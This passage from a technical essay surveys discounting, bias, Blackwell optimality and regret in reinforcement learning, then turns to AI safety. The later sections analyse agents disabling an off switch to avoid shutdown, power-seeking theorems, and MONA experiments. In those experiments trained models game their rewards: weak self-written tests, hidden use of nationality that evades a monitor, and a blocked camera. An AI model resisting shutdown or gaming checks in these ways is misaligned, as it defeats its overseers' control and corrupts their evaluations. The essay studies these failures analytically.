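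No optimal path exists, because the society can always improve a plan by following the discounted optimum for longer before it turns to the infinite future. The criterion is also time-inconsistent, because the weight on a date in the discounted part rises as that date approaches, while the weight on the limit stays the same. Asheim and Ekeland therefore call the search for an optimum "both irrelevant and futile". *Resource Conservation across Generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky Model* (2015), a fuller version of the paper, connects the inconsistency to a general theorem of Jackson and Yariv. They proved that combining different time preferences leads to time inconsistency if the combination is efficient and gives no single preference complete control.

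Asheim and Ekeland look instead for an equilibrium in which each generation does what is best by its own criterion, given what later generations will do. They assume that consumption depends only on the current stock. Many equilibria exist, so they assume that each generation coordinates on one that is almost the best available and expects its successors to do the same, which nearly determines the outcome.

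For example, suppose that a stock of k yields √k a year, the discount rate is 5%, and half the weight is on the limit. An extra unit of stock adds 5% of itself to the yearly yield when the stock is 100, and 2.5% when it is 400. The two criteria lead to the following long-run stocks:

| Starting stock | Under discounting alone | In the coordinated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 225 | 100 | 225 |
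| 400 | 100 | 400 |
| 900 | 100 | 400 |

When the stock is below 100, the weight on the infinite future has no effect. Each generation controls consumption only for an instant, so it cannot build up a large stock and has no reason to save more than it would under discounting alone. It can destroy a large stock, however, and in equilibrium later generations would then settle permanently at a lower level. Between 100 and 400, avoiding that loss is reason enough for each generation to preserve whatever stock exists. Above 400, the extra yield is too small to justify keeping the surplus, so the society consumes it.

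Asheim and Ekeland find these results attractive because the society protects descendants who would otherwise be worse off, but does not save endlessly for descendants who will be better off. But the results depend heavily on coordination. In *A new class of problems in the calculus of variations*, Ekeland, Long and Zhou (2015) derive the criterion as the limit of a criterion with two discount rates, and find a continuum of equilibria with different long-run stocks. A designer therefore can't predict from the criterion alone what agents that reason this way will do.

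The switching example has no equilibrium if we treat the agent at each step as a separate player. The present version prefers to wait if a later version is sure to switch, but prefers to switch now if no later version will, because that gives 0.67 instead of 0.60. No set of expectations is consistent with both responses. Randomising doesn't produce an equilibrium either. If the later versions are certain to switch eventually, every version waits, but if they aren't, the chance that any of them will switch falls towards zero as time passes, and some version then prefers to switch at once.

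### Restricting the choice of plans

Figuières and Tidball (2012), in *Sustainable Exploitation of a Natural Resource*, restore an optimum by restricting the planner's choices. They start with two rules for harvesting a renewable resource. One is optimal under discounting, and the other leads to the green golden rule, the steady state with the highest utility that the resource can sustain forever. The planner may choose only a fixed blend of the two, such as 70% of one rule's harvest plus 30% of the other's.

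A single number between 0 and 1 describes each blend. Under fairly weak conditions, the score varies continuously with that number, so a best blend exists. Considering only blends excludes plans that follow the discounted optimum for a century and then change course. Figuières and Tidball find that in some cases this restriction loses no efficiency and benefits both intermediate and infinitely distant generations.

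The repair depends on a slightly different blend leading to a slightly different stock, as it does in the fishery. The closest equivalent for the switching agent is a fixed probability of switching at each step. Any probability above zero, however small, eventually brings the whole long-run benefit. The agent's score rises towards 0.8 as the probability falls towards zero but drops to 0.6 at zero itself, so again no choice is best. A minimum probability of 0.01 would restore an optimum, with an average delay of 99 steps, but the designer would have to choose the minimum.

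Figuières and Tidball also cite Chichilnisky's 1997 result that, for renewable resources, an unrestricted optimum generally exists only if the discount rate falls to zero over time. The switching agent is an example of why this helps. Delaying the switch by one step gains 0.6 now and loses 1 ten steps later, so delaying is worthwhile only while the current step has more than 1/0.6 times the weight of the step ten steps later. As the discount rate falls to zero, the two weights eventually become close enough that the agent stops delaying.

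### Are these the right demands on an agent's objective?

Chichilnisky defends the axioms on grounds of fairness between generations. This argument applies to an agent if its rewards measure benefits to people who live at different times. It does not apply to a factory or a delivery robot, because time steps are not people and cannot be treated unfairly. The designer of such a system needs another reason to adopt the axioms, such as wanting both good early results and good long-run performance.

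Forbidding a dictatorship of the present is a mistake when the discount represents a real risk of shutdown. The agent will then certainly stop after finitely many steps, so the mixture puts half its weight on a long-run average that the agent will never receive.

Even for an agent that does run forever, the axioms are very easy to satisfy. A weight of one billionth on the long-run average is enough, but it would save Chichilnisky's forest only if the gain from overcutting were tiny. The axioms also don't cover the period between the near future and infinity. Suppose an agent earns 1 for the first 100 steps, nothing until step one billion, and 1 from then on. With γ = 0.9 and equal weights, it scores 0.99999, while an agent that earns 0.99 at every step scores 0.99. Rewards after step 100 have almost no effect on the discounted part, and the outage has no effect on the average because it is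 finite. Asheim and Ekeland raise this concern themselves, pointing out that almost every generation will live in the far but finite future. It seems to me the most serious objection to using the mixture for an artificial agent, whose whole working life after the first few minutes may fall in that period.

Some criteria drop the requirement that a gain for one generation always raise a stream's rank. One of them, rank-discounted utilitarianism, gives less weight to better-off generations instead of later ones. Asheim and Ekeland report that in their growth model it has a time-consistent optimum and conserves large stocks. The criterion protects the far future from becoming worse than the present. It saves the forest, for example, because overcutting leaves infinitely many generations with nothing. But in the switching example, an agent following it never adopts the better method, giving up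 a permanent improvement to avoid ten bad steps. When the rewards are ranked from worst to best and discounted at 0.9, switching at once has a value of 0.35, against 0.60 for staying.

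## Stricter criteria: bias, Blackwell optimality, growing horizons and regret

An agent that maximises a mixture of discounted and average reward can trade one against the other, and it may always gain by waiting a little longer. Stricter criteria avoid this by ranking policies first by their long-run average reward and using the rewards earned along the way only to break ties.

### Bias and overtaking

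The simplest tie-breaker is bias. If a policy has a long-run average of g per step, its bias is the total amount by which its expected rewards exceed g or fall short of it:

bias = lim (n → ∞) of [r(0) + r(1) + … + r(n − 1) − n·g]

If this running total keeps oscillating, the bias is its long-run average instead of its limit. A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among the policies with the highest average reward.

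The idling agent has an average reward of 1 for every ε above 0. Each idle step falls short of that average by 1, and the agent idles for 1/ε steps on average, so its bias is −1/ε. This is −1 if it leaves at once and −10¹² at ε = 10⁻¹², so only the agent that leaves at once is bias-optimal. The agent that never leaves has the highest bias, 0, because its rewards never fall short of its average of 0. Comparing biases is therefore meaningful only between policies with the same average reward.

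Another way to break ties is to compare running totals. A policy is overtaking optimal if, against any other policy, its running total eventually stays level or ahead. Jonsson shows that such a policy may not exist even in a deterministic three-state environment. The example is the earlier choice between the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … and c, 2, 0, 2, …, which have the same average for every c. The first stream's lead alternates between 2 − c and −c. If c lies between 0 and 2, each stream keeps falling behind the other, so neither choice is overtaking optimal.

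Average overtaking instead compares the average lead, which is 1 − c, so the first action is optimal exactly when c is at most 1. In finite environments, this criterion agrees with bias optimality. Jonsson concludes that average reward is not selective enough and overtaking is too selective.

Jonsson also gives a reason to settle on bias rather than some other compromise. Suppose a criterion satisfies five axioms:

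- More reward at any step, with no less at the others, is strictly better.
- Swapping two rewards within a stream makes no difference.
- A stream that is ahead at every late enough cutoff is at least as good.
- Putting the same reward in front of two streams doesn't change their ranking.
- Adding the same stream to both doesn't change it either.

Among policies that depend only on the current state, any policy that is optimal under such a criterion is also bias-optimal. A designer is most likely to reject the second axiom, because it makes a reward worth the same whenever it arrives.

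### The n-discount hierarchy and Blackwell optimality

Suppose the idling agent gets a single reward of 1 when it leaves and nothing afterwards. Every policy then has an average reward of 0. For every ε above 0, the agent is certain to collect the reward eventually, so its bias is 1. A bias-optimal agent must therefore collect the reward eventually, but it may take a trillion steps.

The n-discount hierarchy, which Arthur Veinott introduced in 1969, adds further tie-breakers. A policy is n-discount optimal if, for every starting state and every rival policy, the lower limit of

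(1 − γ)^(−n) · (its discounted value − the rival's discounted value)

is at least 0 as γ approaches 1. The levels start at n = −1. There the difference is multiplied by 1 − γ, which turns discounted totals into averages, so the level is the same as limit-average optimality. At n = 0 the difference stands as it is, and the level is the same as bias optimality. From n = 1 upwards, the factor magnifies differences that vanish as γ approaches 1.

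With the single reward, the agent's discounted value is ε/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). For γ close to 1, this is approximately

1 − (1 − γ)·(1 − ε)/ε

where (1 − ε)/ε is the expected number of steps the agent waits before it collects. Level 1 therefore penalises the delay that bias ignores.

A Blackwell optimal policy is n-discount optimal at every level or, equivalently, optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has such a policy that depends only on the current state.

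| Criterion | What it compares | Idle, then 1 per step forever | Idle, then a single reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit average (n = −1) | Average reward | Leave eventually | Anything, even never leaving |
| Bias (n = 0) | Then total surplus or shortfall | Leave at once | Leave eventually |
| n = 1 | Then the timing of equal totals | Leave at once | Leave at once |
| Blackwell (every n) | Then all remaining differences | Leave at once | Leave at once |

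Each criterion in the table is stricter than the one above it, but overtaking does not fit this order. In a finite environment, an overtaking optimal policy is always bias optimal. It need not be Blackwell optimal, because the overtaking criterion also does not depend on when a single reward arrives. A Blackwell optimal policy is not always overtaking optimal either, as Jonsson's example shows.

### What the ranking leaves open

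Since the average reward always comes first, an agent will accept any early loss for any gain in the average. Suppose it can give up a million units of reward once to raise its reward by a millionth of a unit per step forever. It breaks even after a trillion steps, which takes more than 3,000 years at ten steps a second. Under every criterion in the table, the agent should make this trade. If the machine will run for only ten years, it will recover almost none of the loss. The designer can avoid this by maximising the total reward over those ten years instead.

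*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) gives an example in which a tiny change in θ reverses the ranking of two policies. The first policy has an average reward of 2 and collects an early reward that the second lacks. The second has an average reward of 2 + θ. The first is better if θ is zero or negative, and the second is better for any positive θ.

The guarantee that a Blackwell optimal policy exists is also limited to finite environments. The prize for Hutter's lazy agent depends on the step number, so the agent has infinitely many situations to plan for. Its best step to act is roughly 1/√(1 − γ), which gets later as γ approaches 1. No policy therefore stays optimal for every γ close to 1, so none is Blackwell optimal. Pitera and Stettner (2026) point out in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* that such failures can occur when there are countably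 infinitely many states, unless further assumptions about how the process mixes rule them out.

They also describe a difficulty in finite environments when the agent is risk-averse or risk-seeking. Discounting shrinks the remaining stakes, so the agent's attitude to risk matters less as time passes, and its best rule can change from step to step. A weaker result still holds, which is that for any given step, the rule the discounting agent uses at that step is optimal for the risk-sensitive average if γ is close enough to 1.

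### How close to 1 is close enough?

The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor γ above which every policy that is optimal under discounting is also Blackwell optimal. It exists in every finite environment because the discounted value of a policy that depends only on the current state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such values can cross only finitely many times, so their ranking stays the same above the last crossing.

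In Jonsson's example, the first stream's discounted lead is 2/(1 + γ) − c. At c = 1.01, the second action is Blackwell optimal, but discounting favours it only when γ is above 0.980. At c = 1.000001, γ has to be above 0.999998. The threshold approaches 1 as c does, so no single γ works for all finite environments, even those with only three states.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, therefore restrict the numbers that may appear. The environment has N states, the rewards are whole numbers from −W to W, and every transition probability is a multiple of 1/M. They state their results in terms of the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which is almost the same as 1 − γ when γ is close to 1. At the Blackwell threshold,

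1/ρ ≤ 4·W·M^(N−1)·B

where B is the largest number of ways to choose a subset of one fixed size from N + 1 objects. The bound also holds for games between two opponents who take turns and see everything.

The proof first shows that it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state. Each comparison depends on the sign of a polynomial in ρ whose coefficients are whole numbers of size at most some number H. The nonzero term with the lowest power of ρ has a coefficient of size at least 1, because it is a whole number. When ρ is below 1/(2H), the later terms together are too small to outweigh this term, so the sign cannot change. The paper's main work is keeping H small.

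An example shows that the threshold can be this extreme. An agent can do nothing, for a reward of 0, or attempt a project, for a reward of −1. It succeeds by passing N − 1 stages, each with probability 1/M, and any failure sends it back to the start. Success brings a reward of 1 per step forever. A Blackwell optimal agent keeps trying, because its average reward is then 1. A discounting agent tries only when 1/ρ is above roughly M^(N−1). With seven states and M = 10, this bound is a million, so γ must be above about 0.999999.

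The general bound for environments of this size is 280 million. The polynomials Andersson and Miltersen used in 2009, when they needed only a rough estimate, would give about 10¹¹⁰.

Reversing the signs in the example gives a more harmful case. The agent now earns 1 per attempt, and each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of 1 per step forever. The agent stops taking the risk only above the same threshold.

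The thresholds are lower in deterministic environments. With 100 states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the bound guarantees the best long-run average for any γ above about 0.9999985. Blackwell optimality can require a γ even closer to 1. In the worst deterministic cases, 1/ρ grows faster than any power of N but more slowly than an exponential in N. Allamigeon and colleagues leave the exact growth rate open.

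These are worst cases, and many problems have much lower thresholds. The agent that could give up 0.6 per step for ten empty steps and then 1 forever had a threshold of about 0.950. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, studies the same choice in a general form. An agent can stay where it is for a small reward of ε per step, or travel H steps without reward to a place that pays 1 per step. Staying has the higher discounted value exactly when

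ε > γ^H

For ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000, the agent sets off only if γ is above about 0.9931. If the journey takes a million steps, γ must be above about 0.999993. Denis calls any γ below the Blackwell threshold myopic, so by this definition even 0.99 is myopic for the shorter journey.

Knowing the right γ may still not be enough, because many algorithms guarantee only a policy whose value is within some tolerance of the best. At γ = 0.9932, just above the threshold, travelling is worth 0.160 and staying 0.147. A tolerance of 0.1 is small compared with the values of up to 147 that are possible at this γ, yet it allows the agent to stay forever and earn a thousandth of the best average reward. To rule this out, the designer needs either a much smaller tolerance or a γ well above the threshold, and both make learning harder.

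### What a learner can identify

The stricter criteria rely on exact ties, which a learner with noisy data can never observe directly. In Boone and Tuynman's example, if θ is exactly 0, the learner's estimate of θ will be slightly above 0 about half the time, however much data it has. If it always picks the policy that looks best, it keeps returning to the wrong one.

Boone and Tuynman solve this with an algorithm called HOPE, which treats near-ties as ties. At step t its tolerance is t^(−1/4), which shrinks more slowly than the typical error in the estimates. A true tie therefore stays within the tolerance, while a real difference eventually exceeds it. They prove that the probability of recommending a wrong policy goes to zero at every level of the hierarchy, including Blackwell optimality.

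However, the learner may never be able to confirm that its recommendation is right. Boone and Tuynman show that an algorithm can stop after finitely many steps and guarantee an error probability below a chosen threshold exactly when the environment has only one Bellman optimal policy. Among the actions that preserve the best average in each state, such a policy picks one with the highest sum of immediate reward and the next state's bias. The condition is the same at every level of optimality, so the best average can be certified in exactly the same environments as Blackwell optimality.

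A learner can still certify the policy that avoids delay in the idling example if the agent can return from work to the idle state, which makes the environment communicating, as the theorem requires. Leaving at once and staying at work is then the only Bellman optimal policy, and it remains so under small changes in the rewards. Certification is impossible only in coincidental cases, such as when two different long-run routines have exactly the same average reward.

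### Shorter reasoning in language models

A version of the single-reward problem arises in training language models that reason before answering. Training often gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, a correct answer earns the same reward after 200 tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) as after 2,000, so the objective does not penalize padding.

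Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use discounting to break this tie. Let p be the probability of a correct answer and L the average length of the correct ones. When γ is close to 1, the discounted value is approximately

p·[1 − (1 − γ)·(L − 1)]

A Blackwell optimal policy provably has the highest accuracy of any policy available to the model (level 0 of the hierarchy) and, among the most accurate policies, the shortest correct answers (level 1).

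In the experiments, a correct answer earned γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. The discount did not apply to the final answer or to a separate reward for correct formatting. Discounting the whole response instead lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by about 0.5% to 1%. The models sometimes left out tags the automatic checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers. Penalising the model for moving too far from a regularly updated copy of itself kept it from suddenly learning to stop early.

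They trained four models with and without discounting, using GRPO, a standard algorithm for this kind of training. Where necessary, they adjusted the number of sampled answers so that both versions learned from similar amounts of text. They trained and tested the two smaller models on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder problems. They trained the two larger models on a separate dataset and tested them on four other benchmarks.

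| Model | Test | Accuracy without discounting, % | Accuracy with discounting, % | Mean length without discounting, tokens | Mean length with discounting, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 1,134 | 716 |
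| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.5 | 29.9 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.2 | 27.4 | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.1 | 34.8 | 798 | 684 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter. Accuracy fell slightly in three of the twelve comparisons and stayed the same or rose in the others. The largest gains came on AMC and AIME, which have only a few dozen problems each, so these gains may partly reflect chance.

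The results show that a useful γ exists for these models, but Ayoub and colleagues had to find it by experiment. The bound they prove on the Blackwell threshold depends on the number of states, which for a language model is the number of possible texts, so it would give a γ far too close to 1 to have any effect. They lowered γ until training accuracy began to suffer, and reported the setting with the shortest responses among those that matched the undiscounted model's training accuracy.

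Below the threshold, the model trades accuracy for brevity. At γ = 0.9999, for example, it would give up nearly 1% of its correct answers to save 100 tokens on each of the rest. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ kept shortening the responses but could reduce accuracy.

### A horizon that grows with age

Choosing γ means choosing a time scale in advance. Hutter avoids this with a quadratic discount, which gives the reward at step k (counting from 1) the weight

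1/(k(k + 1))

The weights from step k onwards add up to 1/k, and those from step 2k onwards add up to half as much, so an agent at step k has an effective horizon of k steps. At step 100, for example, it looks about 100 steps ahead. Its horizon in seconds equals its age in seconds, so the length of a step no longer affects how far ahead it looks.

The agent keeps to its plans because each date has a fixed weight, whereas the weights change if a designer raises γ at every step. With the quadratic discount, the lazy agent acts at step 2 and receives a reward of 0.5.

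The agent becomes more careful about permanent losses over time. Suppose that at step k it can gain 1 in exchange for losing 1 per step forever, starting d steps later. The gain has weight 1/(k(k + 1)) and the losses have total weight 1/(k + d), so the agent refuses the trade if d is less than k². At step 10 it accepts a trade whose losses start 101 steps later, but by step 1,000 it refuses any whose losses start less than a million steps later.

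So a young agent may do permanent damage that it would never have chosen when older, even though it is time-consistent. The designer can start the count at 1,000 instead of 1, but then has to choose a time scale after all.

Because the weights decline more slowly, they also protect less against delay. If the reward for acting at step k is k², its weighted value is k/(k + 1), which always increases with k, so the agent never acts. With ordinary discounting at γ = 0.9, it would act at step 19.

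Hutter also proves that the average reward over the first m steps, as m grows, has the same limit as the discount-weighted average of the rewards from step k onwards, as k grows, provided both limits exist. This holds for any bounded reward sequence and any discount weights that never increase and have a finite sum.

Either limit may fail to exist. The rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … have an average of 1/2, but at γ = 0.9 the discounted average alternates between 0.526 and 0.474 forever. With runs of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, the discounted average swings ever closer to 0 and 1, because the runs eventually become longer than the fixed horizon. Under the quadratic discount, the discounted average of this second sequence converges to 1/2. If the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, V exists whenever U does. If it grows at most in proportion to age, U exists whenever V does.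 The quadratic discount's horizon grows in proportion to age, so it meets both conditions, and each limit exists whenever the other does.

The theorem does not show that maximising discounted reward maximises average reward. The factory that sells off its stock has U = 0 and V = 0, and the one that refits has U = 1 and V = 1. But V measures a factory's performance at late times, after the irreversible choice. An agent with γ = 0.9 compares the reward streams from the first step and still sells the stock.

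A growing horizon helps more with learning. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. With any fixed γ below 1, it may settle on an inferior machine, because most of the benefit of better information would come beyond its horizon. Hutter reports that with the quadratic discount, agents can eventually perform as well as if they had known the payouts from the start. This also holds in environments where the agent can always recover from its mistakes.

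### Regret

Regret measures what an agent has lost by a particular time. If g* is the best long-run average, the regret after T steps is

T·g* − (total reward over the first T steps)

A regret bound limits the agent's expected regret after T steps, for every T. If the bound grows more slowly than T, the agent must achieve the best average reward in the long run, but the bound also limits how much expected reward it can lose along the way.

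Suppose an agent guarantees a regret of at most 100√T. If it idles from the start when it could earn 1 per step, its regret after T steps is T, so it must stop idling by step 10,000. If it instead stops idling with a fixed probability ε at each step, its expected regret rises towards 1/ε, and its expected delay must be at most about 24,500 steps to satisfy the bound at every T. The bound therefore rules out the agent that idles for a trillion steps, although that agent's average reward is optimal. For a fixed policy with the best average reward, the regret converges to minus the policy's bias, or oscillates with that value as its long-run average, so a bias-optimal policy has the lowest eventual regret.

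A bound of this form still permits violations that never stop. For example, a penalty of 1 at every time step that is a perfect square adds up to 1,000 after a million steps, while the bound allows 100,000. If an agent has no other losses and no surplus to offset the penalties, only a bound that stops growing would force it to stop incurring them.

Regret also does not count missed rewards that do not affect the best average. The best average for Hutter's lazy agent is 0, so its regret is 0 if it never acts. Denis proposes a discounted alternative, Blackwell regret, which is the gap between a policy's discounted value and that of a Blackwell optimal policy, measured at a discount factor no lower than the Blackwell threshold. Blackwell regret would count missed one-off rewards in finite environments, but calculating it requires knowing the threshold.

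The main limitation is that a learner can guarantee slowly growing regret only if its mistakes are recoverable. Suppose it must choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to 0 forever. Whatever the learner does, its expected regret over T steps is at least T/2 for one of the two arrangements. Boone and Tuynman assume a communicating environment for this reason, arguing that a learner has to explore everywhere and should not be penalised for getting trapped.

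In a communicating environment, the reward an agent can lose through a mistake is limited by the time it takes to undo it. Denis uses the diameter, which is the expected number of steps the quickest route takes between the two states that are furthest apart. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the diameter is 500, a single wrong move loses at most about 500 in total reward, because the agent can travel back to wherever it would rather be. A larger diameter allows larger losses, and the guarantee no longer holds when there is no way back.

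One could instead compare the agent with the best it can still do from its present state. This makes low regret achievable again, but only by leaving out irreversible losses. An agent that has wrecked the factory would have no further regret if it acted optimally from then on.

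## Myopia, patience and long-horizon safety

Bias, Blackwell optimality and regret bounds all push an agent towards patience. Some safety researchers want powerful agents to be less patient, because an agent that counts no reward beyond the next few minutes has no reason to start a plan that takes years. Whether short-sightedness would make an agent safe depends partly on its source.

### Short-sighted objectives and short-sighted agents

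Horizon neglect comes from an objective that counts late steps but gives them very little weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward of a million at step 1,000 counts for about as much as a reward of 43 now, so a large enough late reward can sway the agent. In myopia by design, the designer gives everything after the current step or episode a weight of exactly zero, so later rewards have no influence on the agent, whatever their size.

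Training can also make an agent short-sighted, whatever its criterion. Suppose a team trains an agent at γ = 0.9999, which puts 90% of the weight on rewards after step 1,000, but stops every training run at step 1,000. The agent never experiences a loss that starts later, so it can't learn to avoid one. Longer runs might help, but raising γ would not, because the failure is in the learning rather than the objective.

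The opposite mismatch is also possible, in which a one-step criterion produces behaviour that is coherent over hundreds of steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that language models learn to predict one word fragment at a time and yet write coherent paragraphs.

### The argument for a short horizon

The argument's premise is that a harmful long-term plan lowers the agent's reward early and raises it only later, so only a patient agent will carry it out. If so, a designer can remove the motive for such plans, even ones nobody would have detected, by choosing a criterion with a short enough horizon.

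Resisting shutdown is the usual example. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step, and its operators will switch it off for good after 1,000 steps. It can prevent this only by spending its first 100 steps disabling the off switch, during which it receives no reward.

| Criterion | Value if it accepts shutdown | Value if it disables the switch | Disables it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 1 | 0 | No |
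| Total over 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 900 | No |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 37 | No |
| Discounted, γ = 0.999 | 632 | 905 | Yes |
| Limit average | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The switch is safe as long as γ is below about 0.998. But if the agent could also do the work in the last 100 steps before the shutdown, γ would have to stay below about 0.993. An agent with γ = 0.995 would leave the switch alone at first and disable it in those last steps, because the work would then be close in time to its benefit.

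Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a more general result that doesn't assume discounting. The shutdown problem is to design agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. To be of much use, it should prefer discovering 101 facts at step 2 to discovering 50 at step 1. Suppose it also doesn't care whether it shuts down right after discovering the 50 facts or after one more step in which it discovers nothing. Then it would give up the 50 facts at step 1 to keep the button unpressed at step 2, since this lets it discover the 101. Under discounting, this holds for any γ above 0.495. At γ = 0.9 the agent would give up as many as 90 facts, and at γ = 0.99 as many as 99.

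In the general theorem, an agent counts as patient in a given situation if two things hold. It would accept e less at an earlier step in return for k·e more at a later one, and it would refuse e more at the earlier step if that meant l·e less at the later one. Thornley proves that such an agent will either give up e to prevent shutdown at the later step or give up e to bring it about. The proof compares carrying on as normal with being shut down:

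- If the agent likes carrying on at least as much, then it likes the version with the early sacrifice and the later gain even more. So it prefers that version to shutdown, and will pay e to avoid shutdown.
- If it likes shutdown at least as much, then it prefers shutdown to the version with e more now and l·e less later. So it will forgo e to get shut down.

The proof assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes, that its preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that only the utility at each step and the time of shutdown matter to it. The more patient the agent, the smaller k and l can be, and the more it will sacrifice for the same later stake.

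This supports the first premise. Thornley finds impatience promising but notes that any degree of it sacrifices either usefulness or willingness to be shut down. It is unclear whether people can ensure that interfering with the button requires a greater sacrifice than the agent would accept. The theorem also describes the preferences of an agent that has finished training. It doesn't show that training with a low γ produces an impatient agent, which the second premise requires.

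### Power-seeking as γ approaches 1

The shutdown example used a fixed reward function. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead fix the environment and vary the rewards. For any reward function, they count how many of the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states make a given action optimal.

For example, suppose an agent can enter either an off state, which it can never leave, or a hall with 98 rooms. It can stay in the hall or in any room forever, and each state has a different reward. An agent that counts only the next state's reward compares the off state with the hall and prefers the off state for half of the reassignments of rewards to states. Under limit-average reward, the agent ends up in whichever of the 100 states has the highest reward, which is the off state for only 1 in 100 reassignments. Between these extremes, raising γ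 never increases the share of reassignments for which the agent prefers the off state, because patience only gives more weight to the best room.

Turner and colleagues prove the average-reward half of this for finite environments. If an agent can stay forever either in the off state or in some other state, at least as many reassignments make it optimal to end up elsewhere as to end up off. They also prove, for every γ, that an action tends to be optimal if it leaves open a copy of every option another action would, and more. This result allows ties, such as the even split for the agent that looks one step ahead, and it requires symmetries that many environments lack. A short horizon can therefore weaken the tendency to avoid shutdown, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a short-sighted agent to seek shutdown.

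Turner and colleagues show that their measure of power, roughly the average value an agent could get across many reward functions, varies continuously up to γ = 1, but they leave it to future work to show the same for how often an action is optimal. For a single reward function without ties in the long-run average, the Blackwell threshold already fills this gap. The rewards can be reassigned in only finitely many ways, so some γ below 1 lies above the thresholds of all the resulting reward functions. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents near γ = 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theory to many decision-makers that are not optimal.

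Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that these theorems provide little evidence about catastrophe. An agent may avoid shutdown without seeking anything like control over humanity, just as a person may want money without being willing to rob a bank. It is also unclear why the reassigned rewards should matter, since an agent maximises its own rewards.

Thorstad also challenges the counting argument by imagining that the off state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has 891 states, it contains the highest reward in nine out of ten reassignments, so by the same reasoning most agents would enter and stay. Either this is an easy solution to the shutdown problem, or an agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, in which case the number of states is not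 a good guide to what the agent would do.

The second alternative seems closer to the truth. Designers don't choose rewards at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good ones. The example of the hall and its rooms shows how patience can lead an agent to avoid shutdown, but not how often it will.

### Myopic training with far-sighted approval

MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") is a Google DeepMind training method designed to give agents a short horizon without making them useless. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through an undesired strategy that requires at least two coordinated steps.

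An ordinary agent chooses each action for the reward it brings now plus all the reward it leads to later. Under MONA, the agent maximises only

immediate reward + approval

for the current step, where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future. The foresight comes from the overseer, who must judge the action without seeing its actual consequences. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but nothing later. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards as well.

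MONA was tested in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the task, and then for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code would pass. With MONA, it got a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

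In the second, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned not to trigger the monitor but still used nationality, by describing the same finances more doubtfully for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the application, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

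The third setting was a small grid in which an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the published data for agents with neural-network policies. Ordinary training led to this hack in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

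Farquhar and colleagues gave both kinds of agent the same rewards and changed only the horizon. The hacks therefore meet the test for a criterion-induced failure, but the reward functions are also plainly wrong, since one rewards the agent for a second block that nobody wanted.

The result depends on how the overseer forms its approval. In the loan setting, the researchers also had a frozen copy of a model finish the task and used its score as the approval. The hack came back because the agent learned to pass nationality to the frozen model through the tone of its summary. In the extreme case, where the overseer waits for the real outcome and uses the summed rewards as its approval, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning.

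### Objections to short horizons

A discount factor γ small enough to make a distant reward negligible does the same to a distant harm, and a one-step agent ignores later harm altogether. Such an agent wouldn't poison a river as part of a ten-year scheme, but it might do so to save a little time today.

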